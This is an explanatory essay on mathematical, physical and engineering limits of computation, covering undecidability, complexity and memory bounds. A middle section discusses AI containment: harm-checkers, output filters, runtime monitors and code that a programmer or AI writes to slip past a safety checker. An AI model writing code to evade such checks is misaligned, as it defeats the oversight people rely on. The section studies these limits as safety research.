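# Are there physics-like limits on software? What mathematics, physics and hardware stop programs from doing

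## What kinds of limit can software have?

A program is a finite list of exact instructions for a computer to carry out. In 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, mathematicians proved that no program can do certain precisely defined jobs. Later work identified many other jobs that programs can do in principle but that, as far as anyone knows, would take longer than a person could wait. Physicists and engineers also worked out how little energy a computation could use and how fast a chip can run before it overheats. People often call all of these "the limits of computing", but they rest on very different grounds, and some are far firmer than others.

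Software has both physical and mathematical limits. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that the programmer works "only slightly removed from pure thought-stuff". A sorting program is the same program in a textbook, on a phone or in someone's head, and its text has no weight or temperature. But a program, unlike a poem, also "moves and works", as Brooks went on to say, and every run takes time, occupies memory and turns electricity into heat. The firmest limits are mathematical. They are theorems about programs as abstract descriptions, and they hold whatever the computer's speed or the price of electricity.

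### What counts as a computer

To prove something about all programs, mathematicians need an exact model of the machine that runs them. The usual model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol from a fixed finite set, and a scanner that reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A table of rules, which is the machine's program, gives the next action for every combination of state and symbol: what to write on the square, whether to move the tape one square left or right, and which state to enter. Carrying out one rule is a *step*, and each square is a *memory cell*. Time is the number of steps, and memory is the number of cells the machine visits. A machine reaches at most one new cell per step, so it takes at least as many steps as the number of new cells it uses. *Feasibilism,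 Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) gives this as the reason theorists treat time as the basic resource.

Turing also designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from its own tape. Laptops and phones are universal in the same sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that their memory is limited, unlike a Turing machine's tape.

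Turing modeled his machine on a human "computer", which in 1936 meant a clerk who calculated by fixed rules. Logicians called the clerk's procedure an *effective method*. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an effective method as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs only paper and pencil, and requires no insight. The truth-table test in logic is an example. Given a formula built from true-or-false statements, the clerk writes out every combination of true and false and checks whether the formula is true in all of them. The *Church–Turing thesis*, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective method can.

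The thesis equates an exact concept with an everyday idea, which gives it an unusual status. Turing listed what he took to be the essential features of a clerk's work (a limited stock of symbols, a limited number of squares in view at once, finitely many states of mind) and sketched a proof that a Turing machine can match any worker with those features. Nobody has proved that the list is right. Turing placed claims of this sort "between a theorem and a definition", though a few logicians, including Saul Kripke, have argued that a proof is possible. Much of the evidence for the thesis is that two very different definitions of computability agree. Church's definition used repeated substitution of symbols and Turing's used a machine with a tape and scanner, yet both cover exactly the same functions.

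Whether some physical device could compute what no clerk can is a separate question, and the answer depends on physics. Turing's student Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a mechanical device made of discrete parts can compute only what a Turing machine can, provided that the parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. An imaginary "accelerating" machine shows why he needed these conditions. It performs its first operation in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on, so it completes infinitely many operations within two moments and can answer questions that no Turing machine can. The logician István Németi and his colleagues have proposed a less fanciful design that would use gravity's effect on the passage of time, and they hold that it is consistent with accepted physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the matter as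 open. Nobody has built such a device, and the rest of the theory of computing assumes that nobody will.

### How the work grows

Aaronson (2011) argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the speed of a computation is more than an engineering detail, even when the job is known to be computable. The truth-table test shows why. A formula with three variables needs a table of eight rows, one with 30 variables needs more than a billion, and in general n variables need 2ⁿ rows. The method is sound for any number of variables, but at most sizes the table is too large for it to be useful.

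An *instance* is one case of a problem, such as one formula to test or one map for a route planner. Its size, n, is its length when written down, which can be misleading when the instance is a number. Ladha and colleagues give the example of the Fibonacci sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A request for the billionth Fibonacci number contains only ten digits, but the answer has about 690 million binary digits, so just writing it out takes hundreds of millions of steps.

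A *growth rate* describes how the number of steps rises with n. In the standard notation, a method's running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) whenever n ≥ n₀. A method that takes 5n² + 300 steps is O(n²), because it takes at most 6n² steps when n ≥ 18. The notation omits constants, which can matter in practice. Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that the algorithms with the best growth rate for multiplying large numbers are slower than simpler ones on numbers well short of a thousand bits.

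Even so, differences in growth rate soon matter more than anything else. The table gives times for an imaginary machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, the rate at which an exascale supercomputer does arithmetic. The last two columns give the largest instance that this machine and one 1,000 times faster could each finish in a year.

| Steps needed | Time, n = 50 | Time, n = 100 | Largest n in a year | Largest n in a year, 1,000 times faster |
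|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 10⁻¹⁴ seconds | 5.6 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| n¹⁰ | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 354 | 707 |
| 2ⁿ | 0.001 seconds | 40,000 years | 84 | 94 |

Raising n from 50 to 100 makes no noticeable difference to the running time of the n² method, but it increases that of the 2ⁿ method from about a millisecond to about 40,000 years. A faster machine helps the 2ⁿ method little, as the last column shows. Each unit added to n doubles the method's work, so a machine twice as fast can handle an n larger by one, and a machine 1,000 times faster adds only about ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The same 1,000-fold speedup multiplies the largest n the n² method can handle by about 32. Growth rates are a guide only to large instances. At n = 50 the 2ⁿ method is nearly 90 times faster than the n¹⁰ method, and it becomes slower from n = 59 onward.

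Computer scientists draw their main line between running times that grow as a fixed power of n, which they call polynomial, and running times that grow faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does. *P* is the class of problems that some program solves in polynomial time. Suppose a hostel has a list of guests and knows which pairs are willing to share a room, and wants to form as many pairs as possible. This is the maximum matching problem, and the mathematician Jack Edmonds put it in P in 1965, when the existing theory offered no procedure better than trying the possibilities one by one. (Strictly, P contains only yes-or-no questions, so the problem enters it in the form "can at least 40 pairs share?")

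P also includes problems that take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to solve, which nobody could ever run. Ladha and colleagues concede this, but observe from past experience that the problems people care about nearly always turn out to need only a small power of n. One of their cases is linear programming, the problem of maximising a quantity under a set of linear constraints. Its first polynomial method took on the order of n⁴ steps, with a further factor for the number of digits in the data, and later improvements have reduced the power to about 2.38.

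*NP* is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. One example is whether a given 300-digit number has a divisor, other than 1, below some stated bound. A program can check a proposed divisor with one division, though finding one may be very hard. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a proposed answer.

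A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for all of them. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Many of the scheduling and layout problems that firms would most like to solve exactly are also NP-hard.

These classes would be of limited interest if they changed with the machine. Computer scientists mostly assume that they don't, based on a bolder relative of the Church–Turing thesis called the *extended Church–Turing thesis*. In Andrew Yao's 2003 version, if any hardware device computes a function in time T(n), then a Turing machine computes it in time T(n)ᵏ for some fixed k. For example, if a device needs n² steps and k is 2, the Turing machine needs n⁴ steps, which is slower but still far fewer than 2ⁿ for large n. If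 the thesis is true, no computer that anyone could build, from any material, can solve a problem outside P in polynomial time.

That is a claim about nature, and it could be false. *How Quantum Computers Fail* (2011), by the mathematician Gil Kalai, treats the Church–Turing thesis and its efficient versions as candidate laws of physics. The most serious challenge comes from quantum computers, which in theory can factor numbers in polynomial time. Nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary machine. Kalai therefore also gives a version of the thesis that replaces the ordinary Turing machine with a quantum one.

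### Four kinds of limit

What could remove a limit depends on what causes it. A *mathematical limit* is one that somebody has proved, such as the impossibility of a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Nothing can overturn such a limit, including faster chips and cleverer programmers, but it applies only to the machines the proof covers. The proof covers a laptop because a Turing machine can imitate a laptop. It would not cover an accelerating machine, if one could exist, so such a machine would not refute it.

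A *conjectured limit* is one that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The best known is P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers have no polynomial-time method. If it holds, no NP-hard problem has one either. Disproving the conjecture would remove this limit, and a polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would be enough to disprove it. Proving the conjecture would make the limit a mathematical one. Much of the security of online commerce depends on a narrower conjecture, that factoring large numbers is hard, which could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

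A third kind, the *physical limit*, comes from known physics and applies to every computer, whatever it is made of. For example, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit). A physical limit is only as certain as the theory behind it, so overturning one would take new physics. Markov remarks that the discovery of new particles could make it possible to get around several of these limits.

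Finally, *engineering limits* come from present chips, memory, power supplies and budgets, and investment can move them. A typical example is clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second. According to Markov, an industry roadmap forecast 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that in practice ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have been too awkward to cool. Manufacturers then invested in putting several processors on one chip, which raised the total work per second without raising the clock speed.

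It is easy to mistake an engineering limit for a physical one. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a formula from optics gives the smallest spot that light of a given wavelength can form. For the 193-nanometre lasers in use, that spot is about 69 nanometres across, so features of 65 nanometres should have been out of reach. Markov reports that manufacturers used the same lasers to make chips from the 45-nanometre generation down to the 14-nanometre generation. The formula was correct, but it limited the sharpness of a single spot, and engineers learned to distort the stencil the light passes through so that the blurred image had the shape they wanted.

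The opposite mistake is to treat a growth rate as an engineering limit. If a scheduling program's running time doubles with every extra job, a firm that buys a machine 1,000 times faster can schedule only about ten more jobs in the same time.

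## What can no program do, however long it runs?

No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. This task is the *halting problem*. Yes-or-no problems like this one, which no program can answer correctly in every case, are called *undecidable*. The result goes back to Turing's 1936 paper, and many later proofs show that a task is impossible by showing that a program that could do it could also solve the halting problem.

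Running the program and waiting gives an answer only if the program stops. A program that has run for a year may stop tomorrow or never. Even a short program can run for a very long time before it stops. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a Turing machine with six states and two symbols, and so at most twelve rules, that starts on a blank tape and halts after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. A useful tester would have to work out the answer from the program's text.

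### Why no halting-tester exists

The proof assumes that somebody has written a perfect tester, and derives a contradiction.

1. Call the tester H. It takes the text of any program P and any input x. H always finishes, and it outputs "halts" if P would eventually stop on x and "runs forever" if P would not.
2. A program's text is a string of symbols, so it can itself be an input. A word-counting program, for example, can count the words in its own code.
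3. Use H to build another program, C. Given the text of a program P, C first runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", C enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", C stops at once.
4. Run C on its own text. H must now judge whether C halts on this very input. If H outputs "halts", C loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", C stops. H is wrong either way.

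C is H with a few extra lines, so anyone who had H could write C. Therefore H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it covers a tester built on a neural network as well as methods that nobody has thought of yet. It also holds however long H takes, as long as H eventually answers. Patching H to give the right answer about C doesn't help, because the patched tester is a new program, and step 3 turns it into a new C on which it fails.

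If a program P eventually stops, another program can confirm this by running P and reporting when it stops. No program can confirm every case in which P runs forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares this to watching a kettle, where waiting can confirm that it boils but nothing can confirm that it never will. If a program could confirm every endless run, alternating its steps with those of the first program would always determine whether P stops, which no program can do for every P.

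Knowing whether certain programs ever stop would settle famous questions. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. A short program can check these numbers in turn and stop at the first exception. According to Pérez-Acle, nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. A halting-tester would settle the conjecture by examining the program's code and determining whether it ever stops.

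### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program P halts on input x, we could write a program Q that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts the user's list. Q sorts correctly if P halts on x, and otherwise never reaches the list. Applying the checker to Q would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties, but if a program that never outputs anything already has the property, the second half of Q must be a program that lacks it.

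The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a Turing machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, which would include this one. The theorem also doesn't cover what a program does within a fixed number of steps. For example, you can find out whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

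### What the theorems leave possible

Undecidability is about infinite collections of programs. For one program and one input, one of two trivial testers is always correct, either the program that just prints "halts" or the one that just prints "runs forever". The difficulty is finding out which, and people often can. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

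Even hard cases can sometimes be settled. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state Turing machines remained unsettled. People believed these machines would never halt, but nobody had proved it. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the last of the five-state machines in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. But no single method can settle machines of every size, since it would be a halting-tester.

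Programmers can also make the problem easier by writing code with a proof in mind. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others may do), wrote it in a restricted style and used a proof-checking program to show that its code matches its specification. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the developers needed a proof about only one program and could rewrite any part that was hard to prove correct.

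A general checker is possible too if it may answer "don't know". Many tools that look for errors in code work this way, certifying a program only when they find a proof. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker of this kind always fails to certify some safe programs, and that one of them is about as long as the checker. This program searches for the checker's certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A checker that is never wrong cannot certify the program, so the program never finds a certificate and is safe because it never performs the forbidden action.

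Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that a short trial run usually gave the right verdict. That is some reassurance about code that might get past the checker by accident, but less about code that a programmer, human or AI, writes to get past it.

### Computers with finite memory

Real computers, unlike Turing machines, have a fixed amount of memory, so whether they halt is decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory, counting everything that records its current state, has at most 2ᵐ different configurations. If it receives no further input, each configuration determines the next. After 2ᵐ steps without stopping, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker therefore only has to run the machine for 2ᵐ steps and see whether it has stopped.

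With 20 bits this takes about a million steps. With 80 bits, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about two weeks. With a kilobyte, which is 8,000 bits, it takes about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸.

A cleverer method may do much better on a particular program, but Pérez-Acle argues that no method does so on every program. Suppose a checker must decide whether a program will perform a forbidden action within T steps. One can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early enough for the program to act within T steps, the answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for roughly T steps on this program, and T can be as large as 2ᵐ for a machine with m bits of memory. The checker also needs at least about as much memory as the programs it checks. The argument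 assumes that one program can simulate another without much slowdown, which is true of ordinary computers.

### Can a program decide whether an AI is harmful?

Alfonseca and colleagues adapted the halting proof to AI. They considered a checker that takes any program and input and decides whether the run will harm people. For any Turing machine T and input I, there is a program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out a routine that harms people. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I. A perfect harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so none can exist.

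As a theorem about arbitrary programs this is correct. Their conclusion that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, needs further premises:

- The AI's program can simulate any Turing machine, and its input, the state of the world, may include any input for such a machine.
- The AI's programming language contains an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
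- Containment means stopping the AI whenever it would do harm and letting it run whenever it wouldn't.

The last premise is demanding. A sealed box that never lets the AI act would prevent the harm but fail the definition, because it also blocks harmless runs. According to the paper itself, people could in practice settle for an approximate checker, whose error rate might be arbitrarily small though never zero. The result is therefore much weaker than the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

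CSER objected to the first premise. Developers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they choose which program to build, and they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that restricting the programs would defeat the purpose, since a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a fully general programming language and a view of the whole world. CSER replied that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

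The first premise is also weak because a system that can run any program may still have provable properties. An operating system runs whatever its users install, yet the seL4 developers proved that their kernel stops any program from changing memory it has no permission to change. No such proof exists for a large AI system, and harm to people is far harder to define than access to memory. But the halting problem doesn't explain that gap in present knowledge. CSER didn't claim that AI would be predictable in practice, and named the unintended consequences of complex programs as a serious source of risk.

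*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) turns the reply into a design rule that AI should be built only from parts with proven properties and should always halt. One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and test each output with a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. This makes the problem decidable, but the check is infeasible in practice because even a 100-character message takes about 800 bits, which allows more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs.

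Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, in which a judge examines each output as the AI produces it and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say that writing the judge is the main difficulty. An AI agent also calls its model again and again, so the whole system may never halt even though every call does, and a judge that approves each output hasn't approved the sequence. Capping the number of steps ensures that the system halts, and a program could then in principle decide whether it is safe. The cap doesn't itself make the system safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

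Gumbau Mezquita objects that this settles the question only for one fixed design. If the AI can rewrite itself, developers need to know that every later version will be safe too, and an argument like Rice's shows that no program can decide this for every system and every way of modifying it. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as narrow AI. The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since developers can again restrict what they allow. They could require a proof that each new version is safe before it runs, and a simple program can check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita lists such "proof-carrying code" among the measures that give up some generality, speed or exactness. It would exclude some safe improvements that nobody managed to prove safe, but the theorem doesn't show that the remaining systems would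 be weak.

Some rules can be enforced without predicting what a program will do. If the rule is "never perform this operation", a monitor can run the program in a closed environment and block the operation when the program attempts it. Pérez-Acle points out that a monitor can catch every violation of such a rule, even though no checker can clear every safe program in advance. The method fails for a rule such as "eventually answer every request", because watching a program for a finite time can't establish that an answer will never come. It also fails when steps that are each allowed combine to cause harm.

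### Do people escape these limits?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human mathematicians can do what no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It starts from a formal system F, a fixed set of axioms and rules that is strong enough to do arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. One can write a program q that searches F for a proof that q itself never halts, and that halts if it finds one. If F had such a proof, q would find it and halt. F could then also prove that q halts, by tracing the run step by step, and F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, q runs forever and F cannot prove it. This is a version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Lucas and Penrose held that a mathematician can see that q runs forever, and so knows something that F cannot prove, whichever F anybody proposes as a description of her mind.

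The standard answer is that she has proved only that if F is consistent, q never halts, and F can prove that too. To conclude that q never halts, she would have to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to capture all of her own mathematical reasoning. But people make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, and nobody could write down such an F. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro on the claim that a machine could match human outputs: "What sort of machine? What outputs? And what sort of human?" An imaginary mathematician who never errs might outdo every machine, but real mathematicians have no general method for the halting problem, and Goldbach's conjecture has been open since 1742. A computer can also guess and use fallible reasoning, as people do, so it isn't limited to what one formal system can prove.

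### Could a different kind of machine do it?

The halting proof would not cover a *hypercomputer*, a device that can compute what no Turing machine can. *Non-classical computing* (Cockshott, Mackenzie and Michaelson, 2010) argues that all the proposed designs depend on completing something infinite, such as using infinitely many processors, finishing an endless computation, or sending signals that take no time. One line of work shows that a world of point-like masses obeying Newton's laws would allow such computations, but that more realistic laws of motion would not.

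The gravitational design by Németi and his colleagues would use a rotating black hole to slow time for the user, so that a computer outside could work forever while the user waited a finite time. Cockshott and colleagues object that, according to quantum theory, black holes don't last forever. The physicist Tien Kieu proposed letting a quantum system settle into its lowest-energy state and reading the answer from that state. Critics calculated that this would require either measuring arbitrarily small energies or waiting for a time that no program could compute.

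New physics could overturn these objections, but even a working hypercomputer would have a halting problem of its own. The four steps of the proof would apply unchanged to programs that could use the device, so none of those programs could decide which programs of the same kind halt.

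## How much time and memory must a solvable problem take?

Any program that solves a problem sets an upper limit on the time and memory the problem requires. To prove a *lower bound*, a minimum that applies to every method, mathematicians have to rule out methods that use less, including those nobody has invented. For a few problems, they can do this by simple counting.

### The sorting bound

Suppose a program must put n items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items may start in any of n! orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each starting order needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of results. If 2ᵏ is smaller than n!, two starting orders produce the same sequence. The program then rearranges both the same way and gets at least one wrong. So k must be at least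 log₂(n!), which for large n is close to n log₂ n − 1.44n.

Any method that sorts 100 items by comparing pairs needs at least 525 comparisons on some starting order, because log₂(100!) is about 524.8. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and then merges them, never needs more than 573. A method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 534, so no method can improve on its worst case by more than nine comparisons.

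The bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A teacher with exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can put each paper on the pile for its mark and then stack the 101 piles in order, without comparing any two papers. That takes about one step per paper. A lower bound that holds for every possible program is much harder to prove.

### More time solves more problems

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first general bounds of this kind in 1965. The modern form of their *time hierarchy theorem* applies to two growth rates f and g, such as n² and n³, where g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n). For any such pair, some yes-or-no problem can be solved by a program in O(g(n)) steps but not by any program in O(f(n)) steps. The theorem also requires that a machine can count out g(n) steps in about that time, which holds for all the usual growth rates.

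The proof takes the self-reference from the halting problem and adds a clock.

1. Write a program D whose input is the text of a program P followed by any amount of padding. The total length is n.
2. D runs P on this same input, and stops after g(n) steps of its own. If P has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers "no".
3. Suppose that some P solves the same problem as D in O(f(n)) steps. Imitating P costs D an extra factor of about log f(n), so with enough padding D finishes the imitation in time.
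4. D then gives the opposite of P's answer, so P doesn't solve the same problem after all.

So some problems with an n³ method have no n² method, and some with a 2ⁿ method have no polynomial one. D's own problem is artificial, but in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein found a more familiar example in generalised chess, which is played on an n × n board with more pieces as the board grows. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. They showed how to translate any instance of a problem solvable in exponential time into a chess position, in polynomial time, so that White can force a win exactly when the original answer is "yes". A polynomial method for generalised chess would therefore solve D's problem in polynomial time, which the hierarchy theorem rules out. Generalised chess needs at least about 2 to the power nᶜ steps, for some fixed c above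 zero.

Their version has no rule that ends a long game in a draw. The theorem also doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because it describes how the required time grows with the size of the board, and ordinary chess has only one size. It has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a table listing the best move in each would give any answer in one lookup, though nobody could store a table that large.

### How much memory a long computation needs

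A machine reaches at most one new memory cell per step, so a run of t steps never needs more than about t cells. The argument that made halting decidable on a finite computer gives a bound in the other direction. A machine with s bits of memory that halts must do so within 2ˢ steps, because it cannot repeat any of its configurations, of which there are at most 2ˢ. (If s counts only the tape, the number of configurations is larger by a factor for the internal state and the scanner's position.)

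A run of a trillion steps thus needs at least 40 bits and at most about a trillion. Some programs, such as a simple counter, need only about 40. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that about t/log t cells are enough for any program that runs for t steps. Nobody substantially improved on this general result until 2025, when Ryan Williams of MIT proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that about √(t log t) cells are enough for any Turing machine, even one with several tapes. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound from 25 billion cells to about six million.

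Williams cuts the run into blocks of B steps. Within a block the scanner can move at most B cells, so what the block leaves on the tape depends only on what a few earlier blocks left nearby. Finding the final answer then means evaluating a tree of blocks, up to t/B levels high, in which each block's result takes about B bits. An obvious method works down the tree and keeps one result for every level, which takes B × t/B = t bits and so saves no memory.

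James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to evaluate such trees with less memory. Their method adds intermediate results to memory that already holds other data, and later subtracts them again. All the levels can therefore share one stretch of about B bits, and each needs only about log B bits of its own. The total is B + (t/B) × log B, which is smallest when B is about √(t log t). This gives Williams's bound.

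The method saves memory by keeping few results, so it has to compute the same ones repeatedly, and the repetition multiplies from level to level. Its running time can be as long as 2 to a power of about √(t log t). For a trillion steps, that exponent is in the millions, which makes the method too slow to use. But Williams's theorem does lead to a new lower bound on time. A memory version of the hierarchy theorem shows that some problems solvable with s bits cannot be solved with much less. Together, the two theorems imply that some of these problems need at least about s²/log s steps. Most theorists suspect that the true figure is exponential in s.

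### What else a shortage of memory costs

Too little memory can also make a computer move more data. Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung studied this in 1981, using a machine that can calculate only with numbers in its fast memory, which holds S of them. Its slow memory has no limit. They described a computation as a game, which *Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (2019) summarises. A red pebble marks a value in fast memory and a blue pebble marks one in slow memory. The player has only S red pebbles and tries to make as few transfers between the two memories as possible.

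The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices A and B forms n³ products, each from one entry of A and one of B, and adds each product to an entry of the answer C. Hong and Kung proved that this takes at least on the order of n³/√S transfers, in whatever order the machine forms the products. A later proof uses geometry:

1. Divide the run into stages of S transfers each. During a stage the machine can use only numbers that were in fast memory at the start or arrived later, which means at most 2S entries of A and 2S of B. For similar reasons it can add to at most 2S entries of C.
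2. Picture each product as a small cube inside an n × n × n block, placed so that its shadows on three walls mark the entries of A, B and C that it involves.
3. A solid whose three shadows have areas a, b and c has a volume of at most √(abc). A stage can therefore form at most √((2S)³) products, or about 2.8 × S√S.
4. All n³ products need at least n³/(2.8 × S√S) stages. At S transfers a stage, that makes about n³/(2.8√S) transfers.

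*Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) credits Smith and van de Geijn with a sharper version, 2n³/√S − 2S. Multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about two billion transfers with a fast memory that holds a million numbers, and about 20 billion with one that holds 10,000, though the arithmetic is the same. The limit matters for AI because neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a chip's memory bandwidth determines how long the transfers take. *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) notes that Demmel and Dinh also used Hong and Kung's approach to bound the traffic in convolutional neural networks, a common design for processing images.

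Too little memory can increase the number of examples a learner needs. In *parity learning*, the learner tries to find a hidden string x of n bits. Each example consists of a random string a of n bits and a label that shows whether the number of places where a and x both have a 1 is odd or even.

Take n = 3. The learner sees 110 with the answer "odd", 011 with "odd" and 111 with "even". Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even, and counting 1 + 1 as 0, these are three equations:

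- x₁ + x₂ = 1
- x₂ + x₃ = 1
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₃ = 1. The second equation gives x₂ = 0, and the first gives x₁ = 1, so the hidden string is 101. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove unknowns. A few more than n random examples are nearly always enough, and the number of steps grows only as n³. But the learner has to store about n equations of n + 1 bits each, and *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) puts the memory at (n + 1)² bits.

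A learner with less memory could hold one candidate string at a time and test it on fresh examples. A wrong candidate fails each test with probability one half, so it is usually rejected quickly, but there are 2ⁿ candidates to try. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) proved that any learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory, not just this one, needs exponentially many examples. For n = 1,000 the threshold is 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, while elimination takes about a million bits.

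Raz's learner sees each example once. Reading them again may help, though perhaps not much. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), Garg, Raz and Tal showed that a learner that reads the examples twice still needs at least about 2 to the power √n of them if its memory grows more slowly than n^1.5.

The theorem also yields an encryption method whose security does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Two people share a secret key of n bits, and an eavesdropper with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory cannot break the code, however fast her computer is, unless the pair use it exponentially many times. In practice the guarantee is modest, because even a million-bit key protects only against eavesdroppers with less than five gigabytes of memory, and a phone may have more.

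### Why most experts believe that P ≠ NP

For most problems that people want to solve faster, nobody has a comparable proof. The central open question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

The standard test case is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions with three alternatives each, such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". Checking a proposed setting is easy. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that satisfiability is NP-hard, and Leonid Levin found a similar result independently. The proof turns a run of the checking program for any problem in NP into a formula. The variables record the proposed answer and the contents of every memory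 cell at every step. The conditions require each step to follow from the one before and the checker to finish with "yes". The formula can be satisfied exactly when some answer passes the check.

One reason to believe that P ≠ NP is that a polynomial method for any of thousands of other NP-hard problems would prove P = NP, and nobody has found one, though people in many fields have had strong reasons to look. Another reason comes from approximate answers. If every condition in a 3-SAT formula involves three different variables, a random setting satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average, and a simple program can always find a setting that does at least that well. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas that some setting satisfies completely. If P = NP, it would be a coincidence that the known efficient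 methods and the hardness proofs stop at the same fraction. Similar matches occur in several other problems.

In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P ≠ NP. But the lower bounds that theorists had proved by the start of 2026 were far weaker than the conjecture requires. No one had proved that satisfiability takes an ordinary computer longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to read the formula. Williams had proved that it takes at least about n^1.8 steps for a formula of length n, but only for programs that use very little memory.

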